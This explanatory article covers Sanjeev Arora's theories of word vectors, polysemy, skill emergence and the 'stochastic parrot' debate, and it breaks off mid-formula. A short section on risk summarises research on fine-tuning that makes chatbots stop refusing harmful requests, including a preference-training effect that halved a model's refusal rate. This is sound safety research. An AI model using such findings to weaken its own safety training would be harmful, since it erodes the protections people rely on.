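# Sanjeev Arora's theories of skill emergence and linear structure in language models

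## Who is Sanjeev Arora, and what does he say about whether language models generalize?

Sanjeev Arora is a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton University who looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks learn. Since 2023 he has argued that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, generalize by combining skills learned from their training text to handle cases that appear nowhere in it. He bases this argument on Skill-Mix, a test in which a model must combine randomly chosen skills, and on a theory he wrote with Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind about why abilities appear as models grow. His earlier research includes work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in such systems, and how one vector can hold several meanings.

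### From proofs to neural networks

Arora took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994 and joined Princeton the same year. His first field was computational complexity, the study of which problems computers can solve with a reasonable amount of time and memory. He became known for the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which he and several coauthors proved in the early 1990s. They showed that any ordinary mathematical proof can be rewritten so that a checker can test it by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits, and that a purported proof of a false statement will probably fail this test. It follows, surprisingly, that for several well-known optimization problems, getting within some fixed percentage of the best solution is as hard as finding the best one.

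He also found an algorithm for the travelling salesman problem with cities on a flat map. It comes within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of cities. He shared the Gödel Prize in 2001 and 2010, and his Princeton University faculty biography, *Sanjeev Arora*, also lists the ACM Prize in Computing (2011) and the Fulkerson Prize in Discrete Mathematics (2012).

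Around 2012 Arora turned to machine learning, where many algorithms worked in practice but few had provable guarantees. With Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra, he published a method that provably recovers the topics behind a collection of documents, provided that every topic has an "anchor word" that occurs in no other topic. This approach assumes some simple structure in the data and then proves what a learner can extract from it. Arora has used it again in his work on language models, where it has the same weakness, since a proof applies to real data only to the extent that its assumption about the data holds.

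Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI), a unit for research on large AI models, opened in the autumn of 2023 with Arora as its founding director. According to Fuller-Wright (2023), in *Princeton Language and Intelligence initiative pushes the boundaries of large AI models*, PLI aims to understand AI better at a fundamental level, apply it across academic disciplines, and study its safety, policy and ethical implications. Theorists need hardware to test their theories of large models, and Princeton University's *AI at Princeton* (2024) reported that the university had 300 Nvidia H100 processors for AI research. Arora was still PLI's director in March 2026, when he gave the lecture *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?* (2026) at Harvard. In September 2026, the university placed PLI inside Data and Intelligent Systems, a new academic unit led by Tom Griffiths and Arthur Spirling,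 according to Princeton University's *Princeton strengthens its support for AI and data science scholarship* (2026). Elad Hazan, a former doctoral student of Arora's, leads the unit's new initiative on AI alignment and safety.

### His theory of deep learning in brief

Before he studied language models, Arora worked on why neural networks do well on examples they weren't trained on. This is puzzling because a modern network often has more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, so it could just memorize those examples.

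In 2018 Arora, Rong Ge, Behnam Neyshabur and Yi Zhang used compression to study generalization. If a trained network can be replaced by a much shorter description that behaves almost the same on the training data, the short version cannot have memorized much. One can then bound its error on new data, though the bound does not cover the original network. In 2019 Arora, Nadav Cohen, Wei Hu and Yuping Luo studied implicit regularization, the tendency of a training procedure to settle on simple solutions when many others fit the data equally well. They trained networks to fill in the missing entries of a table and found that extra layers strengthened the tendency towards tables with few independent patterns.

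Very wide networks make the mathematics tractable. As the layers widen without limit, training becomes equivalent to an older statistical method that uses a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. In 2019 Arora, Simon Du and colleagues found how to compute this kernel exactly for image-recognition networks. It scored about 77% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. That was some six points below a comparable network of ordinary width, so the idealization captures much, but not all, of what such networks do.

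Arora's work on generative adversarial networks (GANs) bears most directly on his later claims about language, because it showed that GANs can produce less variety than they appear to. A GAN consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which is trained to tell them from real ones. With Ge, Yingyu Liang, Tengyu Ma and Zhang, Arora proved in 2017 that a generator can fool a discriminator of limited size while producing only a limited variety of images. He, Andrej Risteski and Zhang then tested real GANs using the birthday paradox. If a random sample of a few hundred faces contains near-duplicates, the number of distinct faces the GAN can produce is probably not much larger than the square of the sample size. They found such duplicates.

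### Next-word prediction, loss, word vectors and parrots

A language model learns by predicting the next word (or, more precisely, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* gives the example "Fuel costs an arm and a ___". The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next word, computes a penalty, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. It repeats this over billions of sentences. To write text, the trained model picks a likely next word, appends it and predicts again.

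The penalty is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability q to the word that came next, the loss is log₂(1/q) bits, which is one bit for a probability of one half and ten bits for a probability of about one in a thousand. The average loss can never fall to zero, because people can usually continue a sentence in more than one sensible way. The expected loss is the entropy of human text, which no model can remove, plus the excess loss (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones.

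*Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding* (Chen and Arora, 2024), a set of lecture slides from a Princeton course, shows why a smaller excess loss might mean better understanding. Suppose a glass falls off a table onto a marble floor, and people continue with "shattered" seven times in eight and "bounced" once in eight, while a model with a poor grasp of glass reverses these probabilities. The unavoidable part of the loss is then about 0.54 bits, the model's average loss is about 2.65 bits, and the excess is about 2.1 bits. Chen and Arora take the average excess of a sufficiently large model to be under 0.1 bits, so it can make errors this large at no more than about one place in twenty. As the loss falls, the model must therefore get more of these small judgements right. The arithmetic doesn't show whether it does so by storing phrases about glasses or by something more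 general.

The model represents each word as a vector, a list of typically a few hundred or more numbers learned from the words that occur near it in text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "cat" lies near "dog" and far from "treaty". Relations between words also correspond to simple arithmetic. In the best-known example, from 2013, the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Arora set out to explain this linear structure. He and his coauthors later found that the single vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is close to a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses.

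None of this settles whether a model understands anything. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their coauthors described a language model as a "stochastic parrot". According to Quanta Magazine, they meant that it generates text only by combining information it has already seen, "without any reference to meaning". One can test the claim that models only recombine what they have seen by checking whether a model produces things that aren't in its training text. The claim about meaning is harder to test because the two sides disagree about what would count as evidence.

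### His public case, 2023 to 2026

In *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, a December 2023 talk for the AI safety organization FAR.AI, Arora (2023) described the parrot view as the claim that models "still just repeat the things they've seen in the training data". He complained that existing tests could not settle whether this was true, because developers had learned to tune their models to those tests. He proposed testing for novelty by drawing several skills and a topic at random and asking the model for a short text on that topic that shows all the skills. The number of possible combinations grows so fast with the number of skills that a training set of about 10 trillion words, the size he assumed, could not contain most of them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, managed five skills a good part of the time, and Arora concluded that it was "not a stochastic parrot".

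That conclusion is stronger against the parrot view as Arora stated it than against Bender's original, which allowed the parrot to combine elements. A model that combines familiar elements in a new way is not copying passages, but it takes a further argument to show that the model grasps what the elements mean. Arora offered the beginnings of one in the same talk. He described an odd request about ancient Mesopotamia to which the model gave a reasonable answer, and he reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had begun to cite the example as a sign of understanding.

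A month later, Quanta Magazine brought the argument to a wider public. Hinton called the test "the most rigorous method I have seen" for showing that GPT-4 was more than a parrot. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, thought that a model that could combine any four of a thousand skills must be generalizing. Bender declined to comment, for lack of time. Arora said the work has no bearing on whether what a model writes is accurate. "In fact, it's arguing for originality," he said. Text that nobody has written before is in a sense made up, and he added that the model "has to hallucinate". He also said he found the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 "a little bit eerie".

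By the autumn of 2024 he was teaching the argument. In their slides, Chen and Arora conclude directly from language models' ability to combine skills that the models are not stochastic parrots. They also note that the training text of the leading models is unknown, so Arora's case for novelty is a probability estimate. Nobody had searched GPT-4's training text and found the combinations missing.

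In May 2025 he made a broader case in a talk for the online series Markus' Academy. Balsinde, a doctoral student at the Stockholm School of Economics, summarized the talk in *Parrots No More*. According to Balsinde, Arora described skills as something like programming procedures, and a network as a population of small "experts" whose interactions let it extract the meaning of new text. He also argued that a model has too few parameters to memorize its training data, since it has about a trillion parameters and the data contain some 20 trillion words. That rules out storing all the data verbatim, though a model could still store a great many common passages.

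The same summary discusses at length the self-improvement loops that developers had used to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The developer starts with a large bank of questions whose answers a program can grade. The model tries each question several times, and the developer then trains it further on its own correct answers. The model gets better, including on topics outside the question bank. According to the student, Arora argued that this would make no sense if the model were a parrot, since the loop adds no human solutions for it to copy. The loop only works if the model can already get some answers right, because otherwise there are no correct answers to train on. The summary also says Arora noted that reasoning models trained this way hallucinate more, and that it was unclear whether this was unavoidable.

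Arora later spoke less about whether models copy their teachers and more about whether they can surpass them. In *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, his abstract for the September 2025 Heidelberg Laureate Forum, he disputes the belief that human-made training data sets a ceiling on AI. He also disputes the idea that Gödel's theorem, which shows that no sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic, stands in the way. His answer to Gödel depends on a modest definition of a superhuman AI mathematician, which Mols (2025) reports in *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician* as one that can prove more theorems than humans have. Humans have proved only a small part of what is provable, so a machine can surpass them and still fall far short of proving all of mathematics.

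Skuse, in *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, quotes Arora as saying that superhuman AI is "really likely to happen". Arora expected mathematics to come first because a program can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. This gives a self-improvement loop a grader that does not make mistakes of judgement. Lean also fills the gap he had conceded in 2024, because a new proof that passes the checker is correct as well as original, while a text that combines five skills may be original but false.

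In *LLM Skills and Metacognition*, presented at Harvard's Kempner Institute in October 2025, Arora (2025) credited much of the success of reasoning models to metacognition, a model's ability to name and reason about the skills it uses. He said this ability "appears to arise spontaneously". His Harvard lecture of March 2026 returned to self-improvement more cautiously, and its abstract mentions "important hurdles and open questions". Arora presented Gödel Prover V2, a theorem prover built at Princeton, and a procedure that had set a record on a test of olympiad-level proofs at $20 to $30 a problem. He offered them as evidence that a model can sometimes escape a "cognitive well", where its reasoning is stuck because every small change makes it worse.

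The mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He drew laughter at the Heidelberg forum when he said he really wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Harris (2025) recounts in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*. Fourteen months later, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's models had produced in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) blogged about the news in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and when readers scolded him for demeaning the machines, he had to explain that the title was ironic. Because the models had no existing proof to copy, the episode strongly supports Arora's conclusion about novelty, but it does little to test his 2023 theory, which concerns only next-word prediction and was meant for much simpler systems.

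Some of the people who coined the term "stochastic parrots" have since narrowed it. Margaret Mitchell, a coauthor of the 2021 paper, now says that "AI systems" are not stochastic parrots, according to the LessWrong essay *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*. She defends the phrase as a way to keep people from treating software as human.

### What he has said and published on risk

Arora's Princeton University home page, *Sanjeev Arora*, lists his research interest as mathematical and conceptual understanding "to enable better and safer AI". In 2024 he argued for keeping AI expertise in the open, and Mercer Times' *AI at Princeton* quotes him as saying that universities, as disinterested parties, can "help society and government understand and manage AI". In their 2023 theory paper, Arora and Goyal note that the new behaviours that appear as models get larger matter to discussions of AI safety.

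He also has a grant to apply the theory to risk. Testers usually look for dangerous behaviour by trying to provoke it, which is called red-teaming. This gives only a lower bound on how dangerous a model is, since it may be capable of worse than they find. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Sanjeev Arora*, the project will use skill emergence and metacognition to measure an upper bound. A theory of how skills combine would be useful here because a thousand skills yield about 41 billion different sets of four, far more than any team could test one by one.

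Two 2024 papers Arora coauthored deal with alignment in a more everyday sense, the training that makes a chatbot refuse harmful requests. When a customer trains a chatbot further on harmless data, it often stops refusing some of these requests. Kaifeng Lyu, Arora and colleagues studied this known problem in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* and found that the fixed instructions wrapped around each request make a large difference. The model stays much safer if the customer leaves out the safety instruction during the extra training and puts it back when people use the model.

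The other paper, *Unintentional Unalignment* by Noam Razin, Arora and colleagues, concerns direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The method rewards widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities, but the gap can widen while both probabilities fall. The lost probability goes to other answers, sometimes ones that mean the opposite of what the trainer wanted. The researchers call this likelihood displacement. In one experiment they trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the effect to pairs whose two answers the model represents in nearly the same way, such as two differently worded refusals. Removing those pairs from the training data reduced the effect.

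## How can one word vector hold several meanings?

The word "tie" can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, but it has only one word vector. Arora and four colleagues used a simple probabilistic model of text to argue that such a vector is a weighted sum of vectors for the word's separate meanings, and that a standard algorithm can recover those meanings from the sum. Many researchers in the mid-2010s thought that a single vector blurred the meanings beyond recovery.

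### A random walk that produces text

The model comes from Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. At every point in a text there is a hidden discourse vector c, which stands for what the text is about at that point. It has length 1 and drifts slowly in a random direction from one word to the next. (Arora's later skill graph also explains text by hidden causes.) Given c, the model picks word w with probability

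p(w | c) = exp(c·v_w) / Z_c

Here v_w is the vector of w, and c·v_w is the inner product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Z_c is the sum of exp(c·v) over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. When c points towards clothing, "trousers" and "tie" become likely. People don't write this way, but the model is simple enough that one can calculate which words should occur together.

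The usual measure of that is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(w, w′) = log [ p(w, w′) / (p(w) p(w′)) ]

The PMI of two words is zero if they are unrelated and log 10 if they occur together ten times as often as chance predicts. Researchers already knew that inner products of vectors with only about 300 coordinates could approximate a huge table of PMI values, but they did not know why.

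In the model, c hardly moves between neighbouring words, so both words of a pair come from nearly the same c. Their joint probability is therefore the average, over all directions of c, of

exp(c·(v_w + v_w′)) / Z_c²

The denominator is awkward because it depends on c. Arora and colleagues prove that it is almost the same for nearly every c if the word vectors spread evenly in all directions, a property known as isotropy. They can then replace Z_c by a constant Z. The walk visits all directions equally often, so for any fixed vector u the product c·u behaves like a bell-curve variable with mean zero and variance ‖u‖²/d, where ‖u‖ is the length of u and d is the number of coordinates. For such a variable X with variance σ², the average of exp(X) is exp(σ²/2). This gives

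log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖²/2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖²/2d − log Z

Subtracting the two single-word terms from the pair term cancels Z and the squared lengths, which leaves

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w·v_w′ / d

The proof needs isotropy to show that Z_c is constant. If most word vectors pointed in roughly the same direction, Z_c would be large when c pointed that way and small when c pointed the opposite way, so it would no longer cancel.

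The researchers trained vectors on about three billion words of Wikipedia. They tried 1,000 random directions for c, and Z_c mostly stayed within 10% of its mean. The formula for p(w) also predicts that frequent words have longer vectors, and the squared lengths rose with the logarithm of frequency (correlation 0.75). The fit to PMI was looser, with an average error of 17%. PMI is a small difference between large terms, so small errors in those terms can be large relative to PMI.

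It is puzzling that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" despite an error of 17%, because solving the analogy involves six inner products and the right answer typically beats the runner-up by less than the error. Arora and colleagues again use isotropy to explain this. They assume that words such as "he" and "dress" occur with "king" and "queen" in about the same ratio as with "man" and "woman". Each word in the vocabulary then supplies one noisy equation for the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen". With some 68,000 equations and only about 300 unknowns, most of the noise averages out. By their theorem, the relative error shrinks by a factor of about √(n/d) for n words and d dimensions, which is roughly fifteen here. This also explains why low-dimensional vectors solve analogies better than high-dimensional ones.

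### Are word vectors really spread evenly?

The main criticism of the RAND-WALK model is that word vectors are not isotropic, meaning they don't point evenly in all directions. *IsoScore* (2021) treats it as well known that the average of all word vectors is far from zero, whereas it would be close to zero if they were isotropic. It also cites several studies of later language models, in which a word's vector changes with the sentence, that found the vectors crowded into a narrow cone. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) directs the objection at RAND-WALK specifically and considers isotropy the model's "key postulate".

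Arora and his coauthors had anticipated some of this in RAND-WALK, where they show that the proof does not need truly random vectors. The PMI formula needs only that Z_c be nearly constant for almost all c, and the analogy result needs only that the word vectors together extend far enough in every direction. Both conditions allow words to form clusters. *All-but-the-Top* notes that the match between these relaxed conditions and real vectors "is not immediate", but it proves the main theorem again under its own looser postulate. The PMI formula therefore still holds even though word vectors are not evenly scattered. The test with 1,000 random directions could not have settled the matter, because in 300 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one and would rarely reveal a single direction in which the vectors all lean.

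A second simplification, which matters more for language, is that the model picks each word independently once c is fixed, so it has no grammar. Frandsen and Ge (2019), in *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition*, give the example of "complex number", whose meaning is not "complex" plus "number". They extend the model with a correction term that depends on both words of a phrase.

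Arora, Liang and Ma also used the model to represent whole sentences. Their 2017 method, smooth inverse frequency (SIF), averages the vectors of a sentence's words, giving common words less weight, then removes the direction that the sentences share most strongly.

### The vector of "tie" as a weighted average

The two versions of the work on word senses explain the result differently. The later one, *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2018), changes the random walk so that c follows a Gaussian distribution, which may favour some directions over others. All the words in a short window share one c.

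Suppose that someone sees a window of words and wants to guess c. In this model the best guess is a fixed matrix times the sum of the words' vectors. Someone who sees only the word w should guess another fixed matrix times v_w. The first guess, averaged over all windows that contain w, must equal the second, so

v_w ≈ A × (the average vector of the words in windows around w)

where the matrix A is the same for every word. A word's vector is thus a linear function of its average context.

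The result about senses follows almost at once. Treat the clothing sense and the sporting sense of "tie" as two words, tie₁ and tie₂, that happen to share a spelling. The windows around "tie" are simply the windows around tie₁ and those around tie₂ put together. Its average context is therefore the average of the two contexts, weighted by how often each sense occurs, and a linear map preserves such averages. If 70% of uses concern clothing and 30% concern matches, then

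v_tie ≈ 0.7 v_tie₁ + 0.3 v_tie₂

If the two sense vectors have equal length and are perpendicular, v_tie points about 23 degrees away from clothing, so the sporting sense clearly shifts its direction. With a 99/1 split, the angle is only 0.6 degrees. But the formula is approximate. If the actual vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the predicted one (1 would mean the same direction), the error is about 0.31 of its length. Spread evenly over 300 dimensions, the error is about 0.018 in any one direction. The rare sense contributes only 0.01, and no method can reliably pick out a sense whose contribution is smaller than the error.

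In the earlier version of *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) made artificial ambiguous words by choosing two unrelated words at random and treating every occurrence of either as the same new word. They then computed a vector for the new word while leaving all other vectors unchanged. The new vector lay very close to the plane containing the two original vectors (average cosine 0.97). Unlike in the later version, the more common word's vector had a weight of about 1 and the rarer word's about 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r, where r is the ratio of their frequencies.

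The logarithm comes from PMI. If a context word occurs only near the rarer of the two merged words, it occurs with the merged word exactly as often, but the merged word is 1 + r times as frequent as the rare one. The merger therefore subtracts log(1 + r) from the PMI, whereas the 2018 argument has a division.

For a 70/30 split, the 2016 formula gives weights of 1 and 0.82. For a 90/10 split it gives 1 and 0.52, so the rarer sense has about half the weight of the main one, while the 2018 theorem gives it a ninth. At 99/1 both give the rare sense almost no weight. The 2016 weights are based on measurements, but these were scattered, and the rare word's weight had a correlation of only 0.67 with the logarithm of the ratio. The 2018 weights follow from a cleaner proof, but the proof leaves out the logarithm that many methods of training word vectors use. We therefore know less certainly than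 the theorem suggests how rare a sense can be before it disappears.

The 2018 paper tested its two claims on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. Vectors predicted from average contexts using a fitted matrix A had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 with the actual vectors, compared with about 0.58 without the matrix. Fitting a matrix would improve the match in any case, but the same matrix worked across the entire vocabulary, which is good evidence for the linear map.

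The researchers also merged pairs of words and retrained GloVe. Similarity to the predicted vectors was 0.91 with 10 merged pairs but only 0.77 with 30,000. With that many merged pairs, most of the surrounding words are ambiguous too, which is closer to real language. The senses of a real word are also often related, unlike randomly paired words.

### Atoms of discourse

Knowing that v_tie is a sum does not reveal its parts, because one can split a single vector into a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and his coauthors find the parts by sparse coding, which analyses all the words at once. The input is a finished list of about 60,000 word vectors, and the algorithm needs no further access to the text. It looks for a shared list of m vectors a₁, …, a_m of length 1, and for coefficients α, that make the total squared error

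Σ_w ‖ v_w − (α_w,1 a₁ + … + α_w,m a_m) ‖²

as small as possible, with at most five nonzero coefficients for each word. The algorithm alternates between choosing the best coefficients for the current list and improving the list. The researchers call the resulting vectors atoms of discourse.

The researchers settled on about 2,000 atoms. Runs from different random starting points found largely the same atoms, and combining the lists from two runs and merging duplicates gave a list barely longer than one run's. This suggests that the atoms reflect something in the vectors. The researchers discarded the roughly 100 atoms that had no clear meaning.

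The senses can be identified because words share atoms. With 60,000 words, five atoms each and 2,000 atoms in all, an average atom must help reconstruct about 150 words. An arbitrary piece of v_tie would be useless for the other 149, but a vector for clothing also helps reconstruct "trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat". The random walk explains why such a vector can represent a sense. A discourse about clothing makes all these words likely, so their vectors must point partly in the direction of that discourse.

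The five atoms for "tie" have as their nearest words

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The second and third atoms split what a dictionary would treat as one sporting sense, and the last is a mistake. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong, which is to be expected when every word may have up to five atoms, however many senses it has. They also applied sparse coding to the atoms themselves and found broader topics. For example, the atom for biochemistry is close to a sum of biology and chemistry.

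Hanselowski and Gurevych (2019), in *Analyzing Structures in the Semantic Vector Space*, accept that a word vector is a sum of smaller vectors but reject the idea of a fixed list of meanings. They argue that metaphor and vagueness make a word's meanings a continuum that can be divided in many ways. The two sporting atoms of "tie" fit their view. The stability of the atoms across runs is some evidence against it, but shows only that this algorithm, with these settings, tends to divide the continuum in one way.

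To measure how well the atoms match dictionary senses, Arora and colleagues devised a test called the police lineup. College students described 704 senses of 200 ambiguous words, using eight related words for each sense. For the tool or weapon sense of "axe", these included "handle", "harvest" and "battle". The algorithm receives a word and 20 descriptions, some of which belong to other words, and must pick out those that describe the given word. When it picked four, 63% of its choices were correct and it found 70% of the true senses. Non-native English speakers in graduate school, who had used or studied the language for seven to ten years, did about as well. Three older methods, which cluster the words found near the target, did little better than chance, but they were built to group web search results.

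This is a respectable result for an algorithm that uses no dictionary during training, though the test is easier than finding senses unaided because it supplies the candidates. The scoring rule also adds each description's similarity to the word's ordinary vector to its similarity to the atoms, so some of the success may come from the ordinary vector. The method did better with nouns than with other parts of speech.

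### From word vectors to the inside of a language model

Inside a language model, each word's vector changes from layer to layer depending on the rest of the sentence. Since 2023, researchers have decomposed these vectors, called activations, with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a long, shared list. Researchers call these directions features.

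The learned feature lists share Arora's central idea, including having more directions in the list than coordinates in the vector. Sparse coding was older, and others had already applied it to word vectors. Arora's group added the link to ambiguous words and a theory of why it works. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite the 2018 paper as one source of superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. They say that this idea led to the learned feature lists.

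Arora's algorithm used one vector per word, without the context of a sentence, so the vector for "tie" combined all of the word's senses. A language model computes a new vector for each occurrence and can use the sentence to determine which sense is meant. Its features may therefore represent much more than topics. A sparse autoencoder also computes its coefficients in a single step, while Arora's algorithm searches for them separately for each word. Researchers can also test cause and effect by changing a feature inside a working model and observing its output, which they can't do with a table of word vectors.

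Researchers adopted these lists because single neurons seemed unreadable. In August 2026 Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still described neurons as "polysemantic", meaning that each takes part in several unrelated features. Others were already challenging this. In January Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. (Aryaman Arora is a different researcher from Sanjeev Arora.)

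In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. On this account, neurons often seem to mix unrelated meanings because their original job has expanded. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

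Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, and Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

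They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Within each of the four families of standard (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but the number they needed still grew. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if each neuron is readable, larger models have more neurons to read for each token.

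If Cammarata is right, sparse autoencoders are less necessary than researchers thought, but Arora's result about word vectors still holds. His theory depends only on inner products, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. A single coordinate of a word vector therefore has no special meaning in the theory, and finding directions that do requires something like sparse coding. Neurons are different because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which gives each a role of its own. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects this kind of compression in the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer, but not in the neurons.

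Hewitt (2026) more directly challenges extending Arora's account to language models. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, he trained vectors that steer a language model towards a task when added to its activations. A single vector could steer the model towards four different tasks, depending only on its length. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards a different task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task. In Arora's account, a longer vector means more of the same topic, and a sum of two vectors contains both topics. Hewitt grants that networks hold a surprising amount of linear structure, but his experiments show that a language model need not treat a sum of directions as the sum of their meanings.

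## Why would a larger model become able to combine skills?

Arora's later theory tries to explain emergence, the appearance of new abilities as language models get more parameters and training text. It traces each passage of text to a hidden set of skills, much as his account of word vectors traces each word to a hidden topic. Deriving emergence from the mathematics of training seemed out of reach, so Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, instead assumed a formula for how loss falls with scale and added assumptions about how skills occur in text. From these they proved that a model whose loss follows the formula must become able to combine more skills as it grows.

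### From loss to misunderstanding

The formula is the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to experiments in 2022. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the cross-entropy loss on new text is about

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.61 is the unavoidable loss, and the other two terms make up the excess loss. The constants depend on the type of model and on how it splits words into tokens, but the theory relies only on the formula's general form.

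For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86, of which 0.25 is excess. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the loss is 1.73 and the excess is 0.12, so the total falls by 7% while the excess halves. Increasing only the data tenfold would reduce the excess by less than a third. The formula uses natural logarithms, so an excess of 0.25 is about 0.36 bits, well above the 0.1 bits in Chen and Arora's slides.

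A misunderstanding such as the one about the falling glass adds to the excess. Arora and Goyal give the example of a sentence that Terry Winograd devised in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to mean either group, but a reader who knows something about councils and protests is certain that it means the councilmen, so the entropy of a human answer to "Who feared violence?" is zero. A model that gives each group a probability of one half, as language models did around 2016, has a loss of log₂ 2 = 1 bit, all of it excess.

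Ordinary text doesn't come with questions like "Who feared violence?", so Arora and Goyal imagine that an unknown process adds multiple-choice questions of this kind, called cloze questions, to the texts used for testing. They assume that the model's average loss on these questions is within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss on next-word prediction. This assumption, called "cloze sufficiency", lets them use the scaling law to draw conclusions about understanding.

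They support the assumption with a small theorem. If the vocabulary is divided into two lists and the model is asked which one contains the next word, it will answer wrongly with probability at most √(2ε), where ε is the excess loss at that point in the text. They concede that such questions are fairly artificial. The square root also makes the theorem weaker than the assumption, because halving the excess loss lowers the bound by only about 30%.

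### The skill graph

The rest of the theory concerns a diagram called the skill graph. It has a point for every skill and a point for every text, which is a passage between a paragraph and a few pages long. A line joins a text to a skill if answering the text's questions requires that skill. Winograd's sentence requires pronoun resolution, a grasp of "because" and some knowledge of permits and demonstrations. Another text might require pronoun resolution and knowledge of cooking. Arora and Goyal therefore assume that an unknown process produces each text by drawing k skills at random and writing a passage that requires them all. Chen and Arora call this the mixing assumption.

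A model's competence on a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly on texts that need the skill. Its competence on a k′-tuple, a set of k′ skills, is the share it answers correctly on texts that need all of them. When the model answers a question wrong, the error counts against every skill the text needs, even if a weak grasp of just one caused it. This understates competence, but it lets Arora and Goyal avoid defining what a skill is or what combining two skills means.

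A text counts as failed if the total loss on its questions is at least 1/2. If the average loss per text is δ, the share of failed texts, θ, can be at most 2δ, because a larger share would push the average above δ. Halving the excess loss therefore halves this limit on θ.

### Errors that could fall anywhere

A model that fails 10% of texts could fail far more than 10% of the texts that need a particular skill, even if skills are spread over texts at random, so averaging can't complete the argument. Arora and Goyal point out that the model learned from texts in the same graph, so the texts it fails may depend on the graph in ways nobody understands. For example, it might fail every text that needs irony. With 10,000 skills and eight per text, only one text in 1,250 needs irony, so the model could fail all of them with little effect on its loss.

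The proof must therefore work for any set of failed texts, including the worst one. The model can do arbitrarily badly on one skill, but it cannot do badly on a large share of the skills at once. For any fifth of the skills, an average text needs 1.6 of them, and only about 6% of texts need four or more. There are too few of these texts for the failures to be concentrated in them.

The theorem makes this precise. Let α be the share of skills for which one accepts having no guarantee, and let β, a number above 1, be the multiple of the average failure rate that one tolerates for the rest. Suppose there are far more texts than skills, and that

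H(θ) < kθ · KL(αβ‖α)

Then, almost certainly, at least a share 1 − α of the skills have failures on at most a share βθ of their texts, whichever texts the model fails. Here

H(θ) = θ log(1/θ) + (1 − θ) log(1/(1 − θ))

is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

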